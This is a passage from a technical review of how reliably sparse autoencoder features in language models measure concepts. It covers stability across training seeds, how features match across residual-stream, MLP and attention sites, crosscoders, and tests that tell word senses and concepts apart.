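Something like this seems to happen in GPT-2, where the subspace that best fitted the unstable features of one run also fitted those of other runs well. Gerasimov and colleagues then reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, using 80 true features with unrestricted directions and 20 that lay in one plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

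However, the subspace in GPT-2 is too large to serve as a measure of a single concept. Its effective rank was 59–65% of the available dimensions, or about 450 to 500 out of 768. A researcher whose French feature doesn't reappear in the second dictionary can't use the subspace instead, because it also contains hundreds of other independent directions.

Removing unstable features also did much less damage to the reconstruction and the next-token predictions than removing stable ones. Unstable features were active less than half as often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Many unstable features were labelled as word fragments, such as "Tor" at the start of a word.

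Even when two features have nearly the same direction, they may be active on different inputs, so removing them can have different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations* tested this by removing a feature from an image model, separately removing its match in a dictionary trained with another seed, and comparing the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the change from removing the first feature.

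No pair passed in the three main settings unless its encoder and decoder cosines were both above 0.7. Among the pairs that met this condition, 59%, 79% and 89% passed. A high cosine was therefore necessary in these settings, but in the first one it left a large chance of failure. The paper gives a formula for the same error at the layer where the features are removed:

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine of the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine of the two features' activations across image tokens, and r is the overall size of the second feature's activations divided by that of the first. If r is 1 and both cosines are 0.9, the error is 2 − 1.62 = 0.38, above the limit of 0.25. So two features can have fairly similar directions and activations and still not be interchangeable in an experiment. This matters most for the claim that later layers use a concept, because the evidence for that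 claim comes from ablations.

The same study provides some evidence that unstable features are not just the same content in different coordinates. For each feature, it fitted a weighted sum of the contributions of all the features in the other dictionary. Such a sum should often fit well if the second dictionary had only divided up the same content differently. The three settings had 2,048, 1,222 and 544 weakly matched pairs, and at most 11 passed this test in any setting.

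This isn't decisive, because the weights could only rescale each feature's contribution. In the four-dimensional example, the vector (1, 1, 0, 0) activates two features in each run. No rescaling of the second run's two contributions gives (1, 0, 0, 0), even though the spaces are identical. The image models may also differ from GPT-2 in this respect.

### Splitting the variance by source

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed from the 1960s onwards, can be used to analyze seeds and sites together. It divides the variance in scores among its sources and estimates how consistent the scores would be if some of those sources changed.

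Suppose a researcher scores many texts with French features from several sites and seeds, using activations put on a common scale. The variances below are invented and separate from the numbers in the matrix.

| Source of variance | Amount |
|---|---|
| Concept: differences between texts that appear at every site | .40 |
| Concept-by-site: differences between texts that are specific to a site | .25 |
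| Seed and other error | .25 |

If the aim is to measure what all sites have in common, a score from one site and one seed has a coefficient of

.40 / (.40 + .25 + .25) = .44

Averaging three sites with one seed each divides the other two components by three:

.40 / (.40 + .25/3 + .25/3) = .71

Adding seeds at a single site helps less. Three seeds give .55, and an unlimited number gives only .62, because adding seeds doesn't reduce the concept-by-site variance. The correction for attenuation gives the same limit. Two seeds at one site would correlate (.40 + .25)/.90 = .72, seeds at two different sites would correlate .44, and .44/.72 is about .62.

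The average of three sites has a higher coefficient, but this doesn't make it a better measure, because the calculation treats whatever is specific to each site as noise. That would be reasonable only if the sites were interchangeable. Suppose the stream entering a layer already contains French with strength 2 for one text, and the MLP adds none. For another text, the stream contains no French and the MLP adds it with strength 2. The average of the two sites is 1 for both texts, although the MLP writes French only for the second.

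If a researcher wants to know what a particular MLP writes, the concept-by-site variance is part of the measurement target. The coefficient for one seed is then .72, and averaging three seeds at that site raises it to .65/(.65 + .25/3) = .89. It therefore seems best to average over seeds but keep the sites separate until someone shows that the differences between sites are noise.

The published figures can't replace these invented variances, because a matched share of 42% is a proportion of features, while a reliability describes how closely one feature's scores repeat across texts. To estimate the variances, researchers would have to record the French features' activations on the same texts for several seeds at each site.

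### Different true features on each run

Dictionaries trained with different seeds can have low overlap even if their features are correct. If a model has far more true features than a dictionary has room for, each run could find a different selection of them. *Position* shows a similar effect with artificial data, where 80 learned features had to represent 800 true ones. The learned features had an average cosine of 0.75 with the true features they matched, but only 0.60 with their matches from other runs. Agreement between runs therefore underestimated accuracy, though 0.75 is not especially accurate.

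*Position* also tested a dictionary with more features than it needed, 160 for 80 true ones. The average cosine was 0.95 with the true features and 0.77 between runs. The paper attributes the lower agreement between runs to several valid ways of choosing features. But the 0.95 covers only the 80 learned features paired with a true one, and the other 80 may have been poor, which could also explain the lower agreement.

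In Paulo and Belrose's results, about 35% of the features in a run were absent from all eight other runs. That is far more than the simplest version of the objection predicts, in which each run draws its features at random from a large pool of equally likely ones. With an overlap of 42%, any feature would then have a 58% chance of being absent from another run, and a chance of 0.58⁸, or about 1.3%, of being absent from all eight.

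A more complicated version fits both the 42% and the 35%. It assumes that 38% of each run's features appear in every run, and that the rest come from a pool of rarer features, each with a 7% chance of appearing in a given run. This implies a pool of about 290,000 features. The version could be tested with 96 runs, where fewer than one feature in a thousand should appear in only one run. Paulo and Belrose found that their data fitted a curve on which some features never match one in another run, however many runs are added, but nine runs are few to extrapolate from.

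Peng and colleagues' theory supports only part of the objection. A small dictionary can miss most of the true features, but it should find the most common ones, so training runs on the same data should mostly agree. Unless training falls well short of the best solution, the runs should differ mainly among features that are about equally common and only just make it into the dictionary.

Two further experiments would help:

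- Train a much wider dictionary at the same site and look for the unmatched features of both narrow runs. True features should mostly turn up there, as long as the wide dictionary isn't itself too unreliable.
- Add one run's unmatched features to the other run's dictionary and continue training. If they are true features that the second run missed, they should keep their directions and reduce the reconstruction error by more than the same number of new random features would.

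In an experiment related to the second one, Gerasimov and colleagues built dictionaries from only the least reproducible features and trained them briefly. These dictionaries explained less variance than ones trained from random weights for the same time. But leaving out the common, stable features would have put them at a disadvantage even if every unstable feature were real.

A convincing label is not enough to show that an unmatched feature is real. One of Paulo and Belrose's features had a cosine of only 0.10 with its match, yet its label, "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", predicted its activity with 86.5% accuracy. Heap et al. (2026) warn in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that high label scores don't guarantee that a dictionary has recovered features that matter to the model's computation.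 Gerasimov and colleagues found labels that scored well in dictionaries for a GPT-2 with random weights, but hardly any of those dictionaries' features were stable across seeds.

If the objection is right, researchers can also infer less from a feature's absence. Suppose the residual-stream dictionary has a French feature and the MLP dictionary has none. A French feature at the MLP output might still be one of those with a 7% chance of appearing in each run. Researchers would need about 41 runs without it to reject that possibility at the usual 5% level.

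## Whether features at different sites agree

Retraining a dictionary at one site already changes many of its features, so an MLP feature and a residual-stream feature would disagree somewhat even if the site made no difference. How much more they disagree depends on what counts as a match. Researchers have used three rules:

- Decoder cosine compares the directions that the two features write. It requires only the dictionaries' weights.
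- Activity correlation compares the two features' activations on the same tokens.
- Ablation removes the feature at the earlier site while the model runs and measures how much the later feature's activation changes.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that the first two can vary independently, even when a dictionary reconstructs every activation exactly. It also defines a causal similarity, which compares how the model's output changes when each feature is removed separately. If later layers respond linearly and in the same way to every input, the causal similarity equals the similarity of the features' activity multiplied by the cosine between their directions after the later layers have transformed them. For example, if these values are 0.9 and 0.5, the causal similarity is 0.45. The decoder cosine can't replace the cosine in this product, because later layers can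 change the angle between two directions.

The following invented cases show how the three rules can conflict.

| Case | Cosine | Activity correlation | Effect of removing the earlier feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| An MLP erases most of "Paris" from the stream | −1 | 1 | The later feature gets stronger |
| An MLP detects French along one direction and writes it along a perpendicular one | 0 | 1 | The later feature disappears |
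| Two features write the same direction, one on French novels and the other on French court rulings | 1 | About 0 | None |
| Two earlier features are always active together, and either is enough to activate a later one | Any | 1 | None |
| An opening bracket leads the model to represent the next words as bracketed | Low | About 0 | The later feature disappears |

In the second case, the two features agree about French, but their cosine similarity doesn't reflect this. In the last case, ablation shows a strong connection between features that measure different things.

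*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports a real case similar to the bracket example, in which a feature at an attention output of GPT-2 Small is active inside square brackets. An opening-bracket feature from the preceding MLP contributed 104%, 103% and 314% of the attention feature's activation at three positions in a test string. Contributions can exceed 100% because other features, such as those for closing brackets, subtract from the total. Ge and colleagues calculated these figures from the weights, with the attention pattern held fixed. This avoids a common problem with ablation, where other parts of the model may compensate for whatever is removed.

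A feature can also activate at the wrong times even when its direction is right. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, one SAE feature matched a known feature with a cosine of 0.92 but was never active when the known feature was present. Overall, though, features with higher cosines tended to have more specific ablation effects, with a correlation of 0.66 between cosine and log specificity.

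### Matching by activity

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of successive layers of the residual stream in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*. They recorded the activations of 24,576 dictionary features at each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers on ten million tokens. A feature counted as passed on if it had a correlation of at least 0.95 with some feature in the next layer. By this rule, more than half the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% in the later layers.

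One feature for the word "panic" had close counterparts in each of the first six layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. Their automatic labels varied more than their activity did, from "terms related to panic and anxiety" to "words related to a sense of urgency or crisis". Another pair of features had a correlation of 0.99, although one label referred to cushioning and the other to flat surfaces. Both features probably responded to the word "pad".

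The threshold of 0.95 is strict. A feature for long number sequences had a correlation of 0.82 with a feature for phone numbers in the next layer, too low to count as a match. Balcells and colleagues chose the threshold by reading pairs of automatic labels and judging whether they meant the same thing, so the threshold depends on labels they found unreliable.

Each layer's dictionary also came from its own training run, so differences between runs could account for a good part of the turnover. Measuring that part would require training a second dictionary at each layer and applying the same 0.95 rule.

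Some of the features that disappeared may have split or merged. Balcells and colleagues found no sign of them in the part of the next layer's activations that its dictionary failed to reconstruct. They also found many-to-one relations, which a search for single partners can miss. For example, a layer 2 feature for Estonia was almost never active unless two layer 1 features were active too, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names including Estonia.

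In their ablations, removing a feature had a larger effect, on average, on next-layer features that correlated with it more strongly, but the relationship was weak. The fourth case in the table may partly explain this, since removing one of two redundant causes changes nothing.

### Tracing features by cosine

Balcells and colleagues tried matching features by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, but dropped the method after unpromising early results. *Mechanistic Permutability* got better results with Gemma 2 by matching features across layers using only the dictionaries' weights, after adjusting for differences in scale. Laptev and colleagues extended this approach to the MLP and attention outputs.

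For each feature of the residual stream leaving a layer of Gemma 2 2B, one study found the feature whose decoder direction had the highest cosine similarity to it in each of three other dictionaries: those for the residual stream entering the layer, the MLP output and the attention output. The study used its own attention dictionaries because the directions in Gemma Scope's attention dictionaries have fewer dimensions than the residual stream.

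We can infer where a feature probably came from using the three cosines. If only the match in the earlier stream is close, the layer probably passed the feature on. If only the MLP or attention match is close, that sublayer probably created the feature. If the earlier stream and a sublayer both have close matches, the sublayer probably modified an existing feature. The threshold for a close match differs by layer. In a chain of features about particle physics, one layer 7 feature had a cosine of 0.82 with an MLP feature for datasets and measurements, but only 0.30 with its best match in the earlier stream, a feature for dark matter. Laptev and colleagues called the layer 7 feature modified, although the same numbers could equally describe a new feature.

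They then checked whether the matches were active at the same time. On web text, children's stories, mathematics and Python code, they sorted each active stream feature by which of its three matches were active on that token. This gives seven combinations, plus a class called "From nowhere" for features with no active match. They plotted the shares without stating them as numbers, but the main pattern is clear:

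- "From nowhere" was the largest class overall.
- The share with only the earlier stream match active grew in the last ten layers.
- The share with only the MLP match active shrank after layer 18.
- Classes with an active attention match were rare.

The last result may come from the dictionaries rather than the model. Attention matches were common when the researchers repeated the analysis with Llama Scope, a set of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, and they suspect that their own attention dictionaries were poorly trained.

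The size of the "From nowhere" class is a problem for cosine matching. For these features, the most similar direction at each of the three sites belonged to a feature that was inactive at that moment. Either cosine matching gave the wrong partner or no partner existed. A feature's class also varied with context, so the same feature could seem to come from attention on one token and from both attention and the earlier stream on another.

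For the ablation test, Laptev and colleagues removed the matched features at layers 6, 12 and 18 and counted how often the later feature switched off. It switched off much more often when they removed the closest match than when they removed a random one of the five closest. When several matches were active, they usually had to remove all of the matches to switch the later feature off. They excluded the "From nowhere" class because those features had no active match to remove.

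This test is less independent of the cosines than it may appear. If an MLP feature has activation z and decoder direction d, removing it simply subtracts zd from the stream leaving the layer. For a stream feature with encoder row e, this changes the input by

−z (e · d)

An encoder row often points in roughly the same direction as its decoder, so a high decoder cosine makes a large ablation effect likely before anyone runs the model. The ablation shows that the effect is big enough to switch the feature off, but it provides little evidence about how the model computes anything, because only an addition separates the two sites.

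Long chains of matches can also be unreliable. Laptev and colleagues followed features through the whole model by linking the best matches from one layer to the next. If a feature's direction turns by 26 degrees at each step, every link has a cosine of 0.9, but after three steps the first and last directions may have a cosine of only 0.22. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) notes that matching by decoder vectors is less accurate between distant layers, and compares the features' activation patterns instead.

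The chains can still be informative. In earlier work, amplifying a layer 12 feature labelled as mentions of London led the model to write about fashion and design. Laptev and colleagues traced this feature back and found that its predecessors were related to fashion, which would explain the odd result. But this also means that a chain of good matches can connect two different concepts, such as "fashion" and "London".

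### Triples of features

In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) studied features in threes: a feature s in the stream entering a layer, a feature u in the layer's MLP output, and a feature t in the stream leaving the layer. They trained three TopK dictionaries on Pythia-160M, with 33,024 features each, one each for the stream after layer 7, the MLP output of layer 8, and the stream after layer 8.

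To find promising triples, they calculated how much more active t is when s and u occur together than each would predict separately:

[E(t | s, u) − E(t | s) − E(t | u) + E(t)] / SD(t)

Here E is an average activation and SD(t) is the standard deviation of t's activation. If t averages 5 when s and u are both active, 2 when s is active, 1 when u is active and 0.1 overall, the numerator is 2.1. After the researchers removed triples that occurred too rarely, 262,735 remained from a run of 20 million tokens.

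They tested each triple by removing u's contribution from the MLP output on tokens where s and u were both active. The ablation score is

A = [E(t | s, u) before removal − E(t | s, u) after removal] / SD(t)

and they called a triple strong if A was at least 2 or at most −2. They then checked whether t's decoder direction was close to that of s or u. A smaller run used Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for Gemma 3 4B.

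| | Pythia-160M, layers 7 to 8 | Gemma 3 4B, layers 21 to 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Triples tested | All 262,735 | The top 30,000 of 231,198 |
| Strong triples | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| Strong triples with both cosines below 0.7 | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| Strong triples with both cosines below 0.4 | 62.1% | 18.9% |

A high cosine was still a good sign of an effect. In Pythia, 3,211 triples had a cosine of at least 0.7 between u and t, and 70.2% of them were strong, compared with about 14% of the rest. But those strong triples were only 6% of all the strong ones. Cosines found a larger share of the strong triples in Gemma, where the 30,000 triples with the highest cosines between u and t included 68% of them. Ranking by the cosine between s and t found only 14%. Droste and colleagues tested only the top-ranked Gemma triples, so the two columns aren't directly comparable.

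The 88.0% is not a reliable estimate of how often cosine matching fails, for two reasons. One pair of u and t can appear in many triples, each with a different s, so a few pairs with low cosines could account for a large share of the total. Rare features also reach the threshold for a strong effect easily. If t is active on 0.1% of tokens, always with an activation of 10, its standard deviation over all tokens is about 0.32, so a fall from 10 to 9.3 counts as a strong effect.

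Merging could produce many such effects. Suppose a residual-stream feature combines three perpendicular directions of equal strength. Its cosine with each is 0.58, and removing one lowers its activation by a third. If s and u write two of these directions, the triple can easily be strong even though both cosines are below 0.7.

The ablation also provides little evidence about s, because Droste and colleagues removed u only where s was active and did not compare this with removing u where s was inactive. In a separate test, they removed s and measured u, which changed by at least two standard deviations in 91.9% of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs. This is good evidence that the MLP feature depends on the earlier stream, but it doesn't show that u's effect on t does.

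Given the results of Droste and colleagues, a low cosine is not enough to conclude that two features are unrelated. But the results don't show that the features in strong triples measure the same concept, and Droste and colleagues don't claim that they do. An MLP feature for capital cities might strongly affect a stream feature for France without either measuring the other's concept. Some strong triples have negative scores, meaning that u suppresses t. A test of agreement may therefore be right to reject many of the pairs that cosine matching "missed".

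A better test would require two features to activate similarly on new texts and to have similar effects on later layers when each is removed. For dictionaries trained with different seeds, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* suggests reporting the number of feature pairs that pass such an output test alongside the number with high cosine similarity. Both numbers would also be useful for comparing sites.

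### One dictionary for several layers

Training a single dictionary on several sites avoids having to match features afterwards. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that separate dictionaries can relearn the same persistent direction at every layer. It also distinguishes features that persist across layers from features that several layers build together.

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on residual stream vectors from all layers, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. Each feature therefore has the same direction at every layer, but its activation can differ between layers. Lawson and colleagues expected features to become active at some layer and remain active in later layers.

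Over ten million tokens, most features were active at several layers, but on any one token a feature was usually active at only one. The measure of spread was the variance of the layer number, weighted by activation. For example, a feature that is active only at layer 3 on half its tokens and only at layer 9 on the other half has a variance of 9 overall but 0 on each token. A feature equally active at layers 3 to 9 on every token has a variance of 4 both overall and on each token. Across the models tested, the average variance of a feature over all tokens was 54–88% of the variance for all features together. The variance on a single token was about 1–10% of the feature's overall variance.

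The same direction is often useful at different layers, but a feature's activity at one layer is a poor predictor of its activity at another layer on the same token. This may be partly because the dictionary allowed only 32 active features per vector, so a direction could remain in the residual stream while its feature was no longer among the 32. A feature's direction may also change between layers. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this with linear maps that translate each layer's activations into the final layer's format. Each feature's activity on a single token then spread over somewhat more layers, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

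A crosscoder gives each feature a separate decoder vector at every layer, so the feature's direction can change between layers. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trained one on the residual stream at all layers of an 18-layer model. Most features' decoder vectors were longest at one layer and shrank on either side, often gradually, and many kept substantial length across most or all layers. Their directions were much more stable than chance would predict but still drifted considerably, even between layers where the vectors stayed long. Matching features across these layers by cosine similarity would therefore miss some that correspond.

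A crosscoder computes only one activation per feature for all sites, so the correlation between sites is 1 by construction and can't show that they agree on how active the feature is. Lawson and colleagues considered a similar design and rejected it partly because they couldn't have used it to plot how a feature's activation changes from layer to layer.

The training objective can also favour sharing. Suppose a concept requires a decoder vector of length 1 at each of two sites. Two separate features with activation 1 have a total L1 penalty of 2. Lindsey and colleagues weighted a shared feature's activation by the sum of its two decoder lengths, which also gives 2, so their penalty didn't favour either solution. Using the length of the concatenated vector would have favoured sharing by reducing the penalty to √2, or about 1.41. A crosscoder with a TopK rule also favours sharing, because a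 shared feature takes up one of the k places and two separate features take up two. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a similar built-in preference for shared features in crosscoders that compare two models. Even with a neutral penalty, sharing can leave room for other features in a dictionary of limited width.

Another experiment by Lindsey and colleagues suggests that this preference doesn't explain everything. They trained a crosscoder to reconstruct both the stream entering an MLP and the MLP's output, using only the stream as input. The features fell into three clear groups, which wrote almost only to the stream, almost only to the MLP output, or to both. If the method had forced features to be shared, the first two groups should have been small or absent. The shared features' directions at the two sites were only weakly similar on average, so an MLP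 may often pass on information along a new direction, as in the French example in the table. Lindsey and colleagues presented this work as preliminary.

In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) raised a more serious doubt about crosscoders. They trained crosscoders on eight layers of the residual stream in each of four models and used two measures of how widely each feature is shared across the layers. The first adds up the lengths of a feature's eight decoder vectors and divides by the longest. The second sets one layer's input to zero at a time, measures the relative change in the feature's activation, and divides the sum of the eight changes by the largest. Both range from 1, when a feature uses a single layer, to 8, when it uses all layers equally.

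In Pythia-410M, the average was above 7 for decoder lengths but only about 2 for activations. For example, the activation measure would be 2 if the eight changes were 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and four zeros. A typical feature therefore helped reconstruct nearly every layer but got most of its activation from one or two. The other layers may still have carried the same information, because the encoder can read information shared by several layers from any one of them.

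Demou and colleagues then tied the weights of different layers together in training and hid each layer's input at random 5% of the time, which roughly doubled the second measure. The amount of sharing thus depends heavily on the training method, and it isn't obvious which setting, if any, reflects the model. More sharing also didn't give the best features. The table shows average F1 scores, a measure of accuracy, for classifying texts by topic, language and similar categories.

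| Dictionary | GPT-2 Small | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1.4B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE at each layer | 65.7 | 65.0 | 64.6 | 64.8 |
| Standard crosscoder | 67.6 | 47.4 | 47.0 | 51.2 |
| Tied weights | 78.3 | 74.3 | 78.4 | 81.9 |
| Tied weights and hidden layers | 73.5 | 68.1 | 71.2 | 73.0 |

Tying the weights without hiding layers gave the best scores on all four models, although in Pythia-410M it left the second measure at about 2. These results come from one training run per model and variant.

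Two controls could help separate real sharing from sharing that the method creates. Researchers could train a crosscoder on mismatched data, pairing the stream at one token with the MLP output at an unrelated token. Any features that still wrote strongly to both sites would show how much sharing the method produces by itself. Researchers could also look for the shared features of an ordinary crosscoder in SAEs trained separately at each site. If the sharing is real, the activations of matching features in the two SAEs should correlate on new texts nearly as well as they do between two SAEs trained at the same site with different seeds.

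## Whether features tell concepts apart

"French" features at two sites could correlate almost perfectly and still be poor measures of French, for example because both respond to formal writing in any language. This problem can be detected with three of Campbell and Fiske's four conditions, but checking them requires measuring several concepts at each site. Words with several meanings allow a simpler test, because the concept can change while the word stays the same.

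### Word senses at three sites

Minegishi and colleagues used 1,112 pairs of sentences from Word-in-Context, a dataset in which both sentences of a pair contain the same word. In half the pairs the word has the same meaning, as in an open space in the jungle and the space between someone's teeth. In the other half it has different meanings, as in outer space and the space between teeth. For each sentence they recorded which feature was most active on the word, so each pair has one of four outcomes:

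| | Same top feature | Different top features |
|---|---|---|
| Word has the same meaning | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Word has different meanings | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs with the same top feature. Specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs with different top features. F1 combines recall with precision, TP/(TP + FP), and equals

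2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Minegishi and colleagues compared sites by training dictionaries on the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output of layer 4 in GPT-2 Small. All three dictionaries had 24,576 features, 32 for each dimension, and the same L1 penalty weight. The residual-stream and MLP dictionaries had higher F1 scores, while the attention dictionary had markedly higher specificity. The researchers concluded that attention helps the model distinguish the meanings of a word.

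Their control casts doubt on this reading. They calculated the scores of a dictionary whose features activate at random. Two random choices from 24,576 features almost never match, so this dictionary has a specificity of nearly 1 but recall and F1 close to 0. They therefore advise against interpreting specificity by itself, yet their conclusion about attention relies on it.

F1 has a similar weakness. A dictionary with exactly one feature per word, regardless of the word's meaning, has an F1 of 0.67. The following results are invented and use 100 pairs of each kind.

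| Dictionary | TP | FN | FP | TN | Recall | Specificity | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | .50 |
| One feature per word | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | .67 | .50 |
| Residual stream | 90 | 10 | 60 | 40 | .90 | .40 | .72 | .65 |
| Attention, finer meanings | 50 | 50 | 10 | 90 | .50 | .90 | .63 | .70 |
| Attention, unstable | 20 | 80 | 10 | 90 | .20 | .90 | .31 | .55 |

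Both attention dictionaries have higher specificity and lower F1 than the residual-stream dictionary, as in GPT-2 Small. But the attention dictionary with finer meanings separates the senses better than the residual-stream dictionary, while the unstable one is barely better than guessing. Accuracy distinguishes the two attention dictionaries, and both useless dictionaries have an accuracy of .50.

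Instability is a plausible explanation because attention features often reflect the surrounding text. A feature for questions might be the most active one on "space" in one sentence and inactive in the other, even though the word means the same in both. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the top feature may be unrelated to the word's meaning.

They also tested three published dictionaries, one of which, judging by its file name, covers attention outputs in Pythia-70M. Its specificity was 0.32, compared with 0.38 for a GPT-2 Small dictionary and 0.30 for a residual-stream dictionary from Gemma Scope. The Pythia and Gemma dictionaries had accuracies of 0.51 and 0.52, and F1 scores below the 0.67 that one feature per word would achieve. High specificity doesn't seem to be a general property of attention dictionaries, though these results can't be used to compare sites because the models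 differ.

The settings used for GPT-2 Small also make the result hard to extend. Using the same penalty weight at every site doesn't ensure equal sparsity. One of the ReLU dictionaries had 531 active features per token in a space of 768 dimensions, so it was hardly sparse. By default, the training text came from Word-in-Context, not from a general corpus.

A better test would use many sentences for each sense of a word and edit some of them without changing the meaning, for example by turning "The astronauts walked in outer space" into a question. If the attention dictionary's top feature changes as often after these edits as it does between senses, the features are unstable. The features might instead track finer differences in meaning than the dataset does. The dataset treats a clearing in the jungle and a gap between teeth as the same sense of "space", but a model could reasonably distinguish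 them. If the features reflect that distinction, sentences about clearings should mostly share one top feature, and sentences about teeth should mostly share another.

### Concepts with known labels

In a real corpus, nobody controls how often concepts such as French and parliamentary debate occur together. To control such overlaps, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated about 382,000 training sentences for *From Isolation to Entanglement*. Each sentence is labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other), and they could make positive sentiment and science, for example, occur together more often. They trained several types of SAE and supervised probes on hidden representations of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

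One of their measures, called disentanglement, describes how far a feature is specific to one concept. If R_j is the share of the feature's predictive importance that belongs to concept j, the feature's score is

D = 1 + Σ R_j log R_j

With four concepts and logarithms to base 4, a feature that predicts only tense scores 1, one that predicts tense and voice equally scores 0.5, and one that predicts all four equally scores 0. The SAE features generally scored high, but each concept was spread over many features. A classifier usually needed about ten of them before its accuracy levelled off. A multitrait-multimethod matrix with only one feature per concept at each site could therefore show low agreement just because the two dictionaries divide the same concept differently.

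Mueller and colleagues then steered the model by changing the top feature for one concept. This often affected several other concepts, although the effects of different features hardly interacted. So even a feature that responds to only one concept can affect others when it is changed. The study used one hidden representation per layer and short artificial sentences, so it doesn't show whether features from one sublayer would be more selective than features from another, but its labelled sentences would suit that comparison well.

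A selective feature may still miss many examples of its concept, a problem Messick called construct underrepresentation. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected 15 passages that activated a feature, had a language model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. They worked mainly with Gemma Scope dictionaries for the layer 12 residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. In a dictionary of a million features, 82 of the 1,347 features with good automatic labels were active on at most half the new passages, and 23 were active on at most a fifth.

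The new passages might have been bad imitations. To check this, human judges compared passages with a feature's other examples, without knowing which passages had activated the feature. They rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate it as indistinguishable from the other examples, compared with 83% of those that had activated it.

One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption. When a dictionary has features for both "mathematics" and "algebra", the sparsity penalty discourages using both at once, so the mathematics feature may be inactive on algebra. This should happen more often in wide dictionaries, which have more specialised features. Consistent with this, average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. Sensitivity also rose with L0, so a comparison of sites would have to match both dictionary width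 and L0.

The method would also need changes before anyone used it on attention outputs. Tian and colleagues cut each passage to ten tokens on either side of the active token and dropped any feature that became inactive in more than a tenth of its shortened passages. They also dropped rare features, and only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled from the widest dictionary passed both filters. An attention feature for the topic of a whole text might well depend on words more than ten tokens away, so the first filter could remove the features that distinguish attention outputs from other sites.

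The cleanest test of a label changes one concept and holds everything else constant. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, did this with image models. They matched each human-annotated attribute, such as a spotted breast in photographs of birds, with up to three features. They then edited photographs so that only one attribute changed, and measured whether the matched features switched on or off. Their score is

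Δ_add − Δ_rem

where Δ_add is the average change for the attribute that the edit adds and Δ_rem is the average change for the one it removes. Suppose an edit replaces a plain breast with a spotted one in 100 photographs. If the "spotted" features switch on in 70 and the "plain" features switch off in 60, the score is 0.7 − (−0.6) = 1.3, out of a maximum of 2.

This score dropped to nearly zero for an untrained dictionary and for random activations. Some common measures failed the same check, and one gave the untrained dictionary a higher score than the trained ones. Better matching with the annotations also didn't guarantee better responses to the edits. For TopK dictionaries trained on bird photographs, the matching score kept rising up to 2,048 features, while the score for edits peaked early and then fell sharply.

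Klotz and colleagues trained their dictionaries on embeddings from the image models CLIP and DINOv2, so their results don't directly apply to sites inside a language model. Their method is easy to adapt to text, because text is much easier to edit than photographs. Researchers could translate formal and informal English sentences into French, and make English sentences more formal without translating them. A good French feature should activate when a sentence is translated, but not when only its formality changes. Running the same sentences through dictionaries at all three sites would test the sites on equal terms.

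### Dictionaries with random parts

Even a good score on such a test needs a baseline, such as the partly random dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues, because a dictionary with tens of thousands of features may contain a suitable one by luck. The table averages results over three seeds for one setting, the layer 12 residual stream of Gemma 2 2B with about 160 active features per token. Probing measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept. Editing measures whether changing features can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan without altering other facts about Paris.

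| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | .85 | .72 | .72 |
| Decoder directions fixed at random | .57 | .69 | .55 |
| Decoder directions kept near random starting values | .79 | .66 | .73 |
| Encoder fixed at random | .48 | .64 | .64 |

The main claim, that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, is based on the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline came close on all of them. Across two models and three layers, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, and they always explained more variance.

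The baseline that did best on editing also leaves more room for learning than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues required each decoder direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction r. If f is the direction of a real concept and is perpendicular to r, training can still reach

0.8r + 0.6f

which has a cosine of 0.6 with f. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that the starting directions have practically no chance of coming within a cosine of 0.8 of a given concept. That is correct, but it doesn't rule out a cosine of 0.6. With a stricter limit of 0.95, the greatest possible cosine with f falls to about 0.31. Probing then scored 0.64 and editing 0.68, which is harder to explain by hidden learning.

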